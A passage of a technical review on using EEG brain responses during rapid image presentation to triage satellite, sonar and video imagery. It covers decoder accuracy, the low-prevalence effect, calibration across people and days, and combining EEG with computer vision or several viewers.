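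With no look-alikes, the decoder's AUROC was above 0.97, and it misclassified fewer than 10% of either the targets or the background scenes. When the researchers added unarmed people, the decoder labelled 39% of them as targets and missed more of the armed people than before. The volunteers themselves missed more than twice as many targets as before, and their correct responses took about 600 milliseconds instead of 515.

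Armed and unarmed people evoked similar brain responses from 200 to 400 milliseconds, probably because both were rare and caught the viewer's attention. The responses diverged between 400 and 600 milliseconds, when the viewer was presumably deciding whether the person mattered. A decoder that relies heavily on the earlier part of the response will therefore flag things that are merely unusual.

Marathe and colleagues then simulated a system that sends doubtful pictures back to a person. They measured the decoder's confidence by how far each score lay from the threshold, and assumed that a person with unlimited time would label every doubtful picture correctly. Rechecking the least certain 20% of pictures reduced target detection errors by 36%. Reducing the error rate for unarmed people to 20% would require rechecking about 30% of all pictures.

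Rechecking 30 of every hundred pictures, at one second each, would add 60% to the total time in their experiment, which showed two pictures a second. At ten a second, a hundred pictures would take ten seconds to show and the rechecks another 30, so rechecking would make the search take four times as long.

The decoder's confidence was lower on average for unarmed people, but it misclassified many of them even among its most confident decisions. An analyst who rechecked only the low-confidence chips would miss those errors. In a ranked list, such look-alikes could also push faint or unusual targets further down.

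### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment to measure this effect in visual search, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

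When targets are rare, people might miss them because they are harder to see or because people need more evidence before saying yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations. People required much stronger evidence when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations of the differences between participants. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, so the true average may be lower. People's ability to tell targets from other things did not change significantly.

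A stricter threshold for reporting a target can produce many more misses even when the viewer sees just as well as before. Suppose that each picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a target, and that this amount varies along a bell curve. If misses rise from 7% to 30%, the viewer's threshold has moved up by about 0.95 standard deviations of that evidence. If the viewer had started with false alarms on 7% of the empty pictures, these would fall to 0.8%.

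People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a problem for triage because its first pass should miss as few as possible. The effect could be larger in triage than in most laboratory studies because the targets can be rarer. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of the pictures, and few went below 1%. In a scene with ten targets among 3,300 chips, only 0.3% of the chips contain a target.

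RSVP may not avoid the problem, even though it prevents an analyst from giving up early on a picture, as people sometimes do when a search seems hopeless. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes the misses in moving scenes to people requiring more evidence, not to their stopping too soon. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points to older vigilance experiments, which suggest that people also miss rare signals that appear only briefly.

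EEG could in principle help, since people still seem able to distinguish targets when they are rare. If some brain response reflects the evidence before the analyst decides, a decoder could apply a more lenient threshold than the analyst does. The P300 is a doubtful candidate because it seems to depend at least partly on the decision. Rarity may therefore have opposing effects on it, because a rare target evokes a larger P300 if the analyst notices it, but the analyst is less likely to accept it as a target.

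Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Analysts on a real search don't get it, so their shift may be smaller than in those experiments.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one group tried seven remedies and only one improved detection. That remedy was to insert short periods with many targets and give feedback only during those periods. A triage system could do the same, using known targets, between stretches of real search. However, the remedy also produced more false alarms, and checking false alarms already takes up much of the time that triage saves.

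*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people looking for two kinds of target in a continuous display miss the rarer kind more often. An analyst looking for both helipads and missile sites may therefore be more likely to miss the missile sites, which are probably rarer and may matter more.

### The object nobody expected

An intelligence agency may care most about something it has not seen before, such as a new type of launcher or a familiar one in an unlikely place. Such an object is likely to be both rare and atypical, and each disadvantage makes the other worse. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* explains that, according to current theory, people detect mainly the most visible or typical targets when targets are rare. An unusual launcher may need 200 milliseconds on the screen but appear for only 100, in front of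 an analyst who has become less willing to report a target.

The system is more likely to miss a target if the analyst is looking for something else. *The cost of space independence in P300-BCI spellers*, a study of devices that let people spell by brain signal, describes how a person finds an item in a rapid stream. The person holds a template of the item in mind, and the brain rejects most other items before they reach awareness. An item that matches the template reaches awareness and evokes a P300. A launcher doesn't match the template for a helipad, so an analyst looking for a helipad may neither produce a P300 in response to the launcher nor remember seeing anything to report.

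A visually surprising image chip can score highly whatever it contains, so a target with a startling appearance might still be caught. But people who build military sites often try to make them inconspicuous, and a camouflaged launcher would not get a high score this way.

Software that prepares the chips can cause more misses. Makeig suggested leaving out areas where a target could not reasonably be, such as lakes in a search for tanks. This would save time in a routine search, but analysts would never see an object in an excluded area. The team did not exclude areas this way in its test with analysts.

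Suppose an analyst examines the top 10% of chips. If familiar targets have an AUROC of 0.95, and the scores of these targets and of empty chips follow bell curves of equal width, the analyst will see about 85% of the familiar targets. An unexpected object that evokes no special response is ranked like an empty chip, so the analyst has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If one target in 20 is of this kind, the overall hit rate is still 81%, so it is hard to tell from the average that the system misses nine out of ten unexpected objects.

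DARPA's tests could not reveal this weakness, because the teams told analysts what to look for and counted only those targets. Rare targets are also easier to miss when searching by hand, but an analyst scrolling through a scene can stop at something odd and look around it. In triage, each chip appears for only a tenth of a second, and nobody will return to a low-scoring chip unless the agency checks some of the discarded ones.

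## Does a decoder keep working across people, days and kinds of target?

A decoder usually loses accuracy when the viewer, the day or the kind of target changes, but researchers can now recover much of the loss. In one experiment, a linear decoder's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.67 when the same people came back about three weeks later, and a change to the processing raised it to 0.86. Newer decoders work fairly well even when neither the viewer nor the kind of target was in their training data, although the best of them gets much of its accuracy from software that analyses the pictures.

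Calibration is quick, but it needs pictures with known targets, and an agency looking for a new type of launcher may have few or none.

### Why accuracy drops

A brain response's pattern on the scalp depends on the folds of the cortex and the thickness of the skull, so electrode weights that suit one person can be poor for another. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Cross-Session Dataset for Collaborative Brain-Computer Interfaces*, recorded 14 volunteers who looked for people in street scenes shown at ten pictures a second. Between two of the volunteers, the average responses to targets correlated at 0.83, but the average responses to ordinary pictures correlated at only 0.45. The response to ordinary pictures is largely a 10-hertz rhythm, because every new picture sets off a visual response. A decoder has to pick out the target response against this rhythm, which varies a lot between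 people.

The recording also changes from session to session. The cap never sits in exactly the same place, and some electrodes make better contact than before. *What Does the Brain See?* (2026), which tests ways of identifying pictures from EEG, lists fatigue and changes in the viewer's state as further causes.

Small changes in the signal can greatly reduce a decoder's accuracy because decoders subtract one electrode's signal from another's. In the earlier invented example, subtracting electrode B from electrode A raised the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.71. Suppose the brain's response is the same the next day, but B makes poor contact and picks up an extra 10 microvolts of unrelated noise. B's own background rises only from 20 microvolts to about 22, but the background that remains after subtraction nearly doubles, from 6.3 microvolts to 11.8, and the AUROC falls to 0.62.

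Decoder accuracy also depends on how a person does the task. One UCSD analyst often reported targets that weren't there, and the decoder reached an AUROC of 0.80 on that analyst's training session, compared with 0.97 and 0.93 for the other two. In *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems* (2014), Ries, Gibson and colleagues tested 12 people who searched video-game scenes for armed figures. The decoders were more accurate for people who spotted more targets, with a correlation of 0.71. Some people may therefore be hard to decode because they miss targets, in which case more calibration would not help.

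### From one day to the next

UCSD's early decoder, which averaged brain activity over 10-millisecond windows, had an AUROC of about 0.92 within a session and about 0.87 when the team trained it on one session and tested it on another. The team then switched to the ICA templates described earlier. In five cross-session tests on two volunteers, the new decoder scored between 0.91 and 0.96 using only the shape of the response.

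ICA should help with a shifted cap because the brain sources stay in place when the electrodes move. But the software still has to locate them from the new electrode positions. Makeig planned to readjust the ICA with data from the start of each session, which would also correct for changes in electrode contact.

Zheng and colleagues found a much larger drop. Their volunteers took part twice, 23 days apart on average. Each day had three blocks of 1,400 pictures, and each block included 56 targets. When the researchers trained Columbia's linear discriminant on a day's first block and tested it on that day's other two, its average AUROC was 0.90 on both days. When they trained it on the first day and tested it on the second, the AUROC was 0.67.

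Yet the average response to a target changed little between the two days (correlation 0.90). The decoder had evidently learned details of the first day's recordings that didn't last. To remove these details, the researchers combined the 62 electrode signals into components and ranked them by how clearly each showed the target response. In one volunteer, the first four components had almost the same waveforms on both days (correlations of 0.93 or more). From the ninth component onwards, the correlations were below 0.5.

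Leaving out the unstable components helped a great deal. Across the two days, the AUROC was 0.74 with one component, rose to 0.87 with 21, and fell to 0.67 with all 62. But within a single day, extra components did no harm. A decoder meant to last for weeks should therefore use fewer components than one recalibrated every morning.

UCSD's smaller drop may be due to longer training sessions, since a decoder trained on more examples is less likely to learn accidental details. UCSD also tested few people and left out the bursts they answered wrongly.

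### From airplanes to helipads

The P300 depends more on whether an object matters to the task than on what the object is, so a decoder trained on one target might work for another. UCSD tested this by training two analysts' decoders on airplanes and then having the analysts search for helipads. It trained a third analyst's decoder on helipads from a different part of the same scene.

| Analyst | Training target | AUROC in training | AUROC for helipads, same measure | AUROC for helipads, all bursts |
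|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helipads | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Airplanes | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | Airplanes | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Makeig pointed out that the results over all bursts were consistent with earlier tests that used only airplanes. However, the analysts' own reports account for most of those scores, so the two middle columns are a better guide. They cover only bursts in which the analyst correctly reported a target.

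On that measure, the scores of the two analysts who switched targets fell by 0.31 and 0.22. The switch may have caused some of the drop, but the helipads were also harder to see and often appeared in clusters. The first analyst's score fell by 0.15 with no change of target. Encouragingly, the decoders trained on airplanes ranked helipads at least as well as the one trained on helipads, but the helipad decoder had learned from an analyst who made many errors. Three people are too few to separate these effects.

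### Training on other people

One way to avoid calibration is to train a decoder on many people and hope that it learns what their responses have in common. *EEGFaceSem* (Ma, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training a decoder for each person. Thirty volunteers watched computer-generated faces at two per second and looked for a feature such as a smile or blond hair. The table gives the average AUROC for three decoders, including EEGPT, a large model already trained on other EEG recordings.

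| Decoder | Trained on the same person | Trained on other people | Trained on others, then adapted to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 0.72 | 0.60 | Not tested |
| EEGNet | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| EEGPT | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The linear decoder did badly on people whose data it hadn't been trained on, probably because one set of weights has to be a compromise between many people's brain signals. EEGNet did slightly better when trained on other people's data than when trained on the viewer's own, and better still when it was trained on other people's data and then further trained on the viewer's.

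This doesn't mean that other people's data are better than a full calibration, because each personal decoder learned from only about 220 pictures, which take less than two minutes to show. The volunteers also all saw the same faces, so only the decoders trained on other people had already learned from responses to the test pictures. The more useful result is that a general decoder supplemented with two minutes of a new person's data outperformed a decoder trained on those two minutes alone.

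EEGPT's weak results suggest that size and prior training aren't enough. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) cites a test in which every pretrained EEG model did no better than chance on a person left out of the training data. Imagined speech is much harder to detect than a P300, so this result doesn't predict how well triage will work. But one of the paper's points applies to both tasks. When a decoder fails on a new person, either the method has missed a pattern that people share or there is no shared pattern. In the second case, forcing the new person's data to match everyone else's can make the results worse.

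Several recent methods adapt to a new person without knowing which pictures contained targets. *CHORUS* (2026) predicts how an average viewer would respond to each picture and adjusts the new person's EEG to match. It uses the average viewer as its reference because a new person's responses were more similar to the group average (a score of 0.72) than to an image model's description of the pictures (0.59). *SPSC* (2026) instead guides the adaptation with an image model and overall statistics of the new person's EEG. Both methods are designed to identify which picture a person saw.

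*Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025) is a little closer to triage. Volunteers viewed two faces a second, and the software used their EEG and numerical descriptions of the faces to rank possible targets without a labelled calibration session. None of these three experiments involved searching satellite scenes for rare objects.

### A new person looking for a new target

The test closest to the real problem changes both the viewer and the target. *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI* does this with 71 volunteers. Twenty looked for planes in satellite pictures, 20 looked for cars in drone pictures, and 31 looked for people in street scenes. All of them saw ten pictures a second, about 4% of which contained a target. The researchers trained each decoder on everyone in one task and tested it on everyone in another, so the scenery was new too.

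The ELIPformer decoder combines EEG with CLIP, an image model that learned from captioned pictures to measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. For a new search, someone types the name of the target, such as "plane", and CLIP compares each picture with that word and with the phrase "nontarget background". If the target's name fits better, the software adds the meaning of "target" to its description of the picture, and otherwise it adds the meaning of "nontarget". A neural network then combines this description with the viewer's EEG.

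The typed word is essential. When the researchers added CLIP's picture descriptions without it, balanced accuracy fell to between 62% and 76%, worse than EEG alone in every test. The descriptions recorded what kind of thing was in the picture, but not whether the viewer was looking for it. A network trained on the car search could learn that cars were important, which would not help it find planes.

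| Trained on → tested on | EEG alone | Pictures alone | Both (ELIPformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars → planes | 84.8% | 86.9% | 89.1% |
| People → planes | 81.9% | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Planes → cars | 84.2% | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| People → cars | 79.2% | 79.4% | 85.9% |
| Planes → people | 77.2% | 81.9% | 83.9% |
| Cars → people | 75.2% | 81.8% | 82.9% |

The EEG column shows how well brain decoding transfers. The scores of 75% to 85% are far above the 50% expected from guessing. Transfer was worst in the search for people, where the targets also evoked the most distinctive responses. At one electrode at the back of the head, the average responses to planes and people differed significantly for 45% of the time after the picture appeared, compared with 22% for planes and cars.

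The method in the pictures-alone column needs no viewer, yet it beats EEG alone in five of the six tests. Adding EEG to the pictures raised accuracy by 6 points for cars but by only 2 or 3 points for planes in satellite images. The gain of about one point in the last row was not statistically significant. CLIP dates from 2021, so EEG might add even less to a newer image model.

The researchers compared ELIPformer only with other decoders that used no calibration, the best of which scored 77% to 85%, so they didn't measure how much accuracy is lost by skipping calibration. As a rough comparison, Yu and colleagues' calibrated linear decoder reached 89.7% on aerial images, 5 to 8 points above the uncalibrated EEG results for planes. But the pictures and volunteers were different, so the true loss could be larger or smaller.

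More varied training data made ELIPformer more accurate. Training on two tasks instead of one raised its accuracy on planes to 90.4%. Accuracy was also higher when the same number of pictures was spread across more participants. Trained on the search for people and tested on planes, ELIPformer reached 86.4% with two blocks from each of 25 participants, and 83.7% with five blocks from each of ten. An agency building a general decoder would do better to record many analysts briefly than a few at length.

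In the earlier scene of 3,300 chips with ten targets, 89% accuracy would still mean about 360 false alarms. An accuracy of 83%, close to the average for planes with EEG alone, would mean about 560.

### Tired and distracted analysts

A decoder can also lose accuracy within a session as the analyst gets tired or has more to do. Ries and colleagues asked ten volunteers to look for people in two streams of pictures at once, each showing five a second. The average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for one stream.

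The AUROC for the picture stream stayed at 0.84 when the volunteers had an easier second task, pressing a key whenever a green dot appeared on a map. But they caught 87% of the dots, compared with 91% when the map was their only task. A steady decoder score therefore doesn't guarantee that the analyst is keeping up with other work.

Decoders can be useful in a busy setting. In a simulated vehicle patrol, 14 people used decoders trained in an earlier session while also watching for roadside bombs and answering the radio. They found an armed person in an average of 14 seconds, compared with 38 when they steered a camera to search. Accuracy was similar, at 85% and 80%. However, the task was much easier than ranking thousands of image chips, because the stream contained only pictures selected in advance and the system offered its top three for the person to confirm.

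In January 2006, Honeywell filed for patents on two ways to deal with changes in the viewer's state. *Method and system for user sensitive pacing during rapid serial visual presentation* (Mathan, Dorneich and colleagues, 2007) proposes changing the speed of the display. In its example, an attentive viewer sees each picture for 20 to 100 milliseconds, and a viewer whose attention has lapsed sees each for about 300 milliseconds. The display pauses if the viewer looks away, and after a blink it returns to the last picture shown before the eyes closed.

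*Rapid serial visual presentation triage prioritization based on user state assessment* (Mathan, Dorneich and colleagues, 2013) describes the other design, which keeps the display the same but changes what happens to the pictures afterwards.

| | Viewer in a good state | Viewer in a poor state |
|---|---|---|
| Brain response detected | Check first | Check next |
| No brain response | Lowest priority | Show again |

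The main benefit is in the bottom right. An ordinary system treats a picture that evoked no response as empty ground, even if the analyst blinked or was half asleep.

Showing analysts the chips they missed while blinking would add little time. According to the patent, people blink about once every six seconds, for 80 to 100 milliseconds. In the five and a half minutes it takes to show DARPA's test scene, an analyst would blink about 55 times and miss one or two chips each time. Showing those chips again would take up to 11 seconds, for a maximum of 110 chips. Analysts may also hold back some blinks until the pause between bursts.

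Wandering attention is harder to detect. The patent relies on changes in brain rhythms, such as stronger activity at 4 and 14 hertz along the middle of the head when a person is less alert. But the software that recognises those changes is another EEG decoder, and it may also need recalibrating for each person and day. A decoder calibrated at full speed also might not suit recordings made with a slower display, because at 300 milliseconds per picture, a one-second window contains the responses to three or four pictures instead of ten.

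In its patents, Honeywell planned to calibrate its decoder at the start of every session. The system could optionally mix known pictures into the search and use the responses to them to retune the decoder. The patents give no test results, so they don't show whether either approach would have caught more targets.

### How test scores become inflated

Overlapping windows can easily produce a misleading score. In the experiment with faces, each window ran from 0.2 seconds before a picture appeared to 0.9 seconds after, so it included the first 0.4 seconds of the next picture. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap by having a linear decoder classify each face using the window for the face before it. The AUROC should have been 0.5, but it was 0.58. When they ended the window before the next face appeared, the AUROC fell to 0.52.

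At ten pictures a second, the windows overlap much more, so splitting them at random between the training and test sets is riskier. The usual precaution is to set aside whole blocks of pictures for testing.

Random splitting doesn't always raise the score. Ma and colleagues' linear decoder had an AUROC of 0.72 whether they split the windows at random or held out whole blocks. Each block mixed targets and non-targets in random order, so identifying the block didn't help the decoder tell them apart. If an experiment put all the targets in one block and all the non-targets in another, a decoder could succeed just by detecting that the viewer had become sleepier.

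Researchers can also inflate a result by using the test data to choose their settings. Zheng and colleagues kept 21 components in their cross-day test because that number gave the highest AUROC on the second day's data. A real user would have to choose the number before the search, without knowing where the targets were. The inflation is probably small here, because the same number was used for all 14 volunteers. The volunteers also pressed a key for every target, so the decoder may have detected preparation for the movement as well as recognition of the target.

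Leaving out the bursts that people answered incorrectly also makes a decoder look better, but this can't be done in a real search, where nobody knows which answers are wrong. For one pair of UCSD sessions, the AUROC was 0.94 when the team counted only the bursts that the volunteer answered correctly and 0.90 when it counted all of them, although other settings may also have differed.

A fair test for operational use would hold out analysts, days, kinds of target and regions together, because a working system will have to handle all these changes at once. Researchers would fix the settings and threshold in advance, keep targets as rare as they are in real scenes, and count every chip, including those shown during a blink. They would also score a calibrated decoder and an image model on the same chips to measure what calibration and EEG each add.

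Such a test needs more targets than most experiments with realistic scenes have had. If an analyst's true hit rate is 90%, researchers would need about 140 targets to measure it to within 5 percentage points. At ten targets per scene, that means 14 scenes, which would take about two hours and 20 minutes to triage at Kruse's estimate of ten minutes each. A session that long would also show whether accuracy falls as the analyst tires.

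## How have brain signals been combined with computer vision and with other viewers?

Researchers have run computer vision before, after and alongside human viewing, and they have pooled the EEG of several people. Most of these combinations beat EEG alone, but fewer beat the software alone. The experiments rarely show whether a gain came from the brain signal or just from having a person look at what the software had found.

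The best order of software and viewer depends on whether the software has a description of the target. If it does, it can search the scene first and pass the likely places to a viewer, whose EEG weeds out false alarms. If not, the viewer can look at a sample first, and the software can then search for more pictures like the ones that evoked a response. The software and viewer can also score the same chips separately, and another classifier can merge the two scores. ELIPformer, the decoder that combined EEG with a typed target name, works this way.

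### Software first: Columbia's C3Vision

Columbia called its system C3Vision, short for cortically coupled computer vision, and built two versions. The version for known targets starts with software that describes an object as an arrangement of parts. An airfield, for example, consists of straight runways and buildings, and a building consists of lines. The software applies rules about how the parts fit together. Because real images contain many broken and blurred edges, it also weighs the evidence for and against each match. A separate classifier sorts patches of ground about 200 metres across by type, such as forest, desert or dense city, to help rule out unlikely areas.

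The software gives a confidence score to each point on a grid and cuts out a chip centred on every point that scores above a threshold. Sajda and colleagues wanted this stage to miss as little as possible, even if it produced many false alarms, and used the EEG to remove them.

In the missile-site test described earlier, viewers saw the software's 40 best candidates mixed with 760 other chips. The EEG scores eliminated about half of the false positives without losing a site. However, the researchers could set a cut-off that kept every site only because they knew where the sites were.

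The EEG step may also have taken more time than it saved. Halving the false positives among 40 candidates removes fewer than 20 chips, which saves less than 100 seconds at five seconds each, while showing all 800 chips took 160 seconds. If the software had produced 800 candidates, halving the false positives would have saved about half an hour for the same 160 seconds of viewing, so an EEG filter is most useful when the software's list is long and mostly false positives.

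### Viewer first: spreading labels through a graph

The other version of C3Vision is for targets that nobody has described to the software. In *Brain state decoding for rapid image retrieval*, Wang, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2009) proposed using EEG to detect objects of any kind in a small set of pictures, then searching a larger collection based on those detections.

The search relies on a graph, a network in which each picture is a point and similar pictures are linked. A Columbia patent, *Rapid image annotation via brain state decoding and visual pattern mining* (2014), explains how to build one. The software measures features such as colour, texture and edges, calculates how similar each pair of pictures is, and weights the link between them by that similarity. It then drops weak links or keeps only a fixed number of nearest neighbours for each picture.

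Labels spread along the links. In one standard method, which Chang (2012), in *Visual Search Engine*, lists among the classical ones, labelled pictures keep their labels and every other picture takes the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

*f*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*f*ⱼ ÷ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the score of picture *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its link to picture *j*.

In an invented example, a viewer has seen three of five chips. The EEG decoder correctly labelled helipad A as a target (1) and roof D as empty (0), but wrongly labelled bright roof E as a target (1). The viewer has not seen helipad B or roof C. The links between the chips are A–B (0.9), B–C (0.3), C–D (0.6), C–E (0.6) and D–E (0.9).

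| Chip | EEG label | Score after spreading | Score after removing E's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, helipad | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, helipad | Not seen | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| C, roof | Not seen | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| D, roof | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E, bright roof | 1 (wrong) | 1 | 0.08 |

Helipad B gets a high score although nobody has looked at it, which is the purpose of the method. But the mistake about E has also spread to roof C, which gets a score of 0.58.

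Columbia's software therefore looks for labels that don't fit their surroundings, a step the group calls self-tuning. In simplified form, it tries to minimise a cost with two parts:

cost = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ)² + *μ* Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The first part grows when similar pictures have different scores. The second grows when scores depart from the labels *y*, and *μ* sets its weight. In the example, E's label is the suspect one, because removing it cuts the first part from 1.25 to 0.18, while removing A's label would cut it only to 1.20. The real software repeatedly deletes the label that fits worst, adds the most promising new one and recalculates the scores.

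A decoder usually marks far more chips as empty than as targets, and the larger group could dominate the result. The patent's software therefore gives both groups the same total weight. Within each group, a chip with many strong links counts for more than an isolated one.

Sajda and colleagues tried this in a search for helipads. They cut a satellite image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels into chips of 500 by 500, showed them at ten a second and passed the EEG scores to the graph. Of the 20 chips that the EEG ranked highest, nine (45%) were false positives. Label spreading with self-tuning reduced the number of false positives in the top 20 to three (15%).

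Self-tuning was essential. In another comparison, where EEG alone had an error rate of about 65% in the top 20, spreading the labels without correcting them helped only slightly. The result also depended on how many EEG labels the software used, and the researchers had not yet found a way to choose the best number automatically.

This test was easier than a real search because the researchers must have known where the helipads were to centre each one in its chip. The top 20 chips also don't show how many helipads ranked lower.

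Chang reports 12 cases, from four people who each looked for three kinds of target. Label spreading clearly improved the results in eight of them, but when the EEG decoder failed, the combined system failed too. In the invented example, if the decoder had missed A and marked only E, the software would have searched for bright roofs.

One remedy is to collect more responses from the viewer. In *Closing the loop in cortically-coupled computer vision*, Pohlmeyer, Wang and colleagues (2011) had the software choose new pictures to show after each round of label spreading, until the system settled on a final ranking and a guess at what the viewer was looking for. The rankings were better than those from EEG alone and those from a single pass through the graph. Extra rounds give the viewer more chances to respond to a target, but a kind of target that never evokes a response can still drop out of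 the search, so an analyst's blind spots could pass into the software.

### Merging the scores: mines on the sea floor

The most detailed comparison of software, viewers and the two combined used sonar rather than satellite images. *Automated Detection of Mine-Like Objects in Side Scan Sonar Imagery* (Barngrover, 2014) used 450 images that an underwater vehicle had recorded in San Diego Bay, containing 150 views of inert practice mines. Nineteen volunteers from UCSD and a Navy research centre viewed five image chips a second while wearing a wireless headset with nine electrodes, and C3Vision decoded their EEG.

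Barngrover first tried using brain signals without computer vision, cutting each sonar image into 16 overlapping chips. Six volunteers looked at 3,920 chips and did poorly. The mines were small and could appear anywhere in the chip, so a fifth of a second per chip was not long enough to find them.

Barngrover then added software, trained on 975 other sonar images, to screen the imagery before the viewers saw it. A mine on the sea floor reflects sound strongly and casts a shadow, so the software slid a small window across each image and compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles within it. To make the software stricter, he required some of the neighbouring windows to look like a mine too. Each place that passed became a chip of 100 by 50 pixels with the suspected mine near the middle.

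| Neighbouring windows required | Mines found by software alone | False alarms per sq km | Chips passed to viewers | Filler chips added | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 146 | 4,384 | 0 | 13 |
| 2 | 96% | 28 | 870 | 2,580 | 6 |
| 4 | 90% | 11 | 415 | 2,985 | 5 |

With the loosest setting, the software alone was more accurate overall than any of the 13 viewers working from its output, although one viewer's EEG removed about 50 false alarms per square kilometre while keeping the hit rate high. With the middle setting, one of six viewers beat the software, and a couple of others beat it at some thresholds. With the strictest setting, two of five viewers did substantially better than the software. The volunteers differed between settings, so some of the pattern may be due to who happened to take part.

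Viewers can't find targets that a strict first stage has filtered out. At its strictest setting, the first stage missed 16 of the 150 mines, which limited the combined system to a hit rate of about 90%.

Barngrover added filler chips because nearly a third of the 415 chips selected by the software contained a mine, and he wanted targets to make up only about 4% of the stream. The filler was 2,985 chips of ordinary sea floor, so 88% of the chips the viewers watched did not need checking. The stream took more than 11 minutes to show. Looking at the 415 chips directly, at two seconds each, would have taken 14 minutes and required no cap, calibration or second look afterwards.

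The filler may have inflated the results as well. Barngrover, Althoff and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects* that these chips were easier than the software's real false alarms and helped viewers tell mines from everything else. An operator in the field would also have to guess how many filler chips to add, since the number of mines would be unknown.

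In the final version, Barngrover gave a support vector machine 34 brightness measurements of each chip from the software, along with the EEG scores of all the viewers (six people for the middle setting and five for the strictest). He trained it on half of the 450 images and tested it on the other half. This combined classifier outperformed both the software alone and the best single viewer with the software.

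This is promising, but the new classifier combined human and machine scores, pooled scores from several people, and had extra training on images from the same set. A classifier trained on the 34 measurements alone, or on the EEG scores alone, would have shown which of these changes mattered. The 150 views also came from only 17 mines, which the vehicle passed repeatedly, so the same mine probably appeared in both halves.

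UC San Diego's *Computer scientists combine computer vision and brain computer interface* described the method as considerably faster than visual inspection by an expert. Barngrover's experiments don't support that comparison, because they measured accuracy and did not time an expert.

### Filtering false alarms for soldiers

DARPA reported a much larger benefit from EEG in another programme, the Cognitive Technology Threat Warning System (CT2WS), which began in 2008 and was meant to help soldiers spot distant people and vehicles. Its developer, HRL Laboratories, described a head-worn device in *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011). The version DARPA announced a year later had a 120-megapixel video camera on a tripod, and the soldier wore only the EEG cap. Software picked out possible threats from a 120-degree view and showed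 them to the soldier at about ten images a second.

The field figures appear in DARPA's *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection* (2012):

| | Camera and software | With a person wearing the EEG cap |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per hour | 810 | 5 |
| Targets recognised | Not given | 91% |

Adding a commercial radar raised detection to 100%. For comparison, DARPA said that soldiers using existing binoculars, cameras and portable radars missed at least 47% of targets.

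The EEG step removed more than 99% of the false alarms, far more than the roughly half that Columbia's EEG scores removed. DARPA's announcement doesn't give enough detail to explain this result. It leaves out the number of viewers and the software's own hit rate, so we can't tell how many real targets the EEG step threw away.

The software's mistakes were probably easy for a person to reject. DARPA's examples, a passing bird and a swaying branch, look very little like a soldier or a truck. Anyone might have dismissed most of the mistakes at a glance, with or without a cap. DARPA did not report a comparison with a viewer who pressed a button.

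The test conditions may have been unusual too. DARPA counted 2,304 "target events" an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds. DARPA doesn't define the term, but if these were real targets, they were far more frequent than on a quiet watch, where almost every alarm is false. According to MIT Technology Review, the person in the experiments reviewed footage shot at military test sites in desert and rain forest. The article gives false-alarm rates of 35% for the software alone and 0.2% for the full system, which are DARPA's figures of 810 and 5 divided by 2,304. The two accounts therefore rest on the same test and don't independently confirm each other.

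DARPA said it was passing CT2WS to the Army's Night Vision Lab. CT2WS, C3Vision and the sonar study all used software that is older than the AI models now used to analyze imagery. Better first-stage computer vision would send the viewer fewer false alarms caused by birds and branches, but the remaining false alarms would be harder to reject.

### Why several viewers help

Averaging across people works like averaging repeated showings to one person, but it takes no longer than a single showing because everyone watches at the same time. It works best when the viewers' errors are independent.

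Errors are seldom fully independent. If the errors of any two viewers have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average noise is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) ÷ *n*

times that of one viewer. As *n* grows, this falls towards *ρ*, not towards zero. The table shows what this does to a group whose members each have an AUROC of 0.80, if scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Viewers | AUROC with independent errors | AUROC if errors correlate at 0.3 |
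|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 10 | Above 0.99 | 0.92 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Different viewers are likely to make some of the same errors in image search. In the experiment with animals at 20 pictures a second, eight volunteers tended to miss the same animals, because the misses depended mostly on the pictures and their order. Showing the chips to each viewer in a different order should make some of these errors independent, since a startling roof would no longer come just before the same helipad for everyone. It wouldn't help viewers spot a launcher too unfamiliar to recognise in a tenth of a second.

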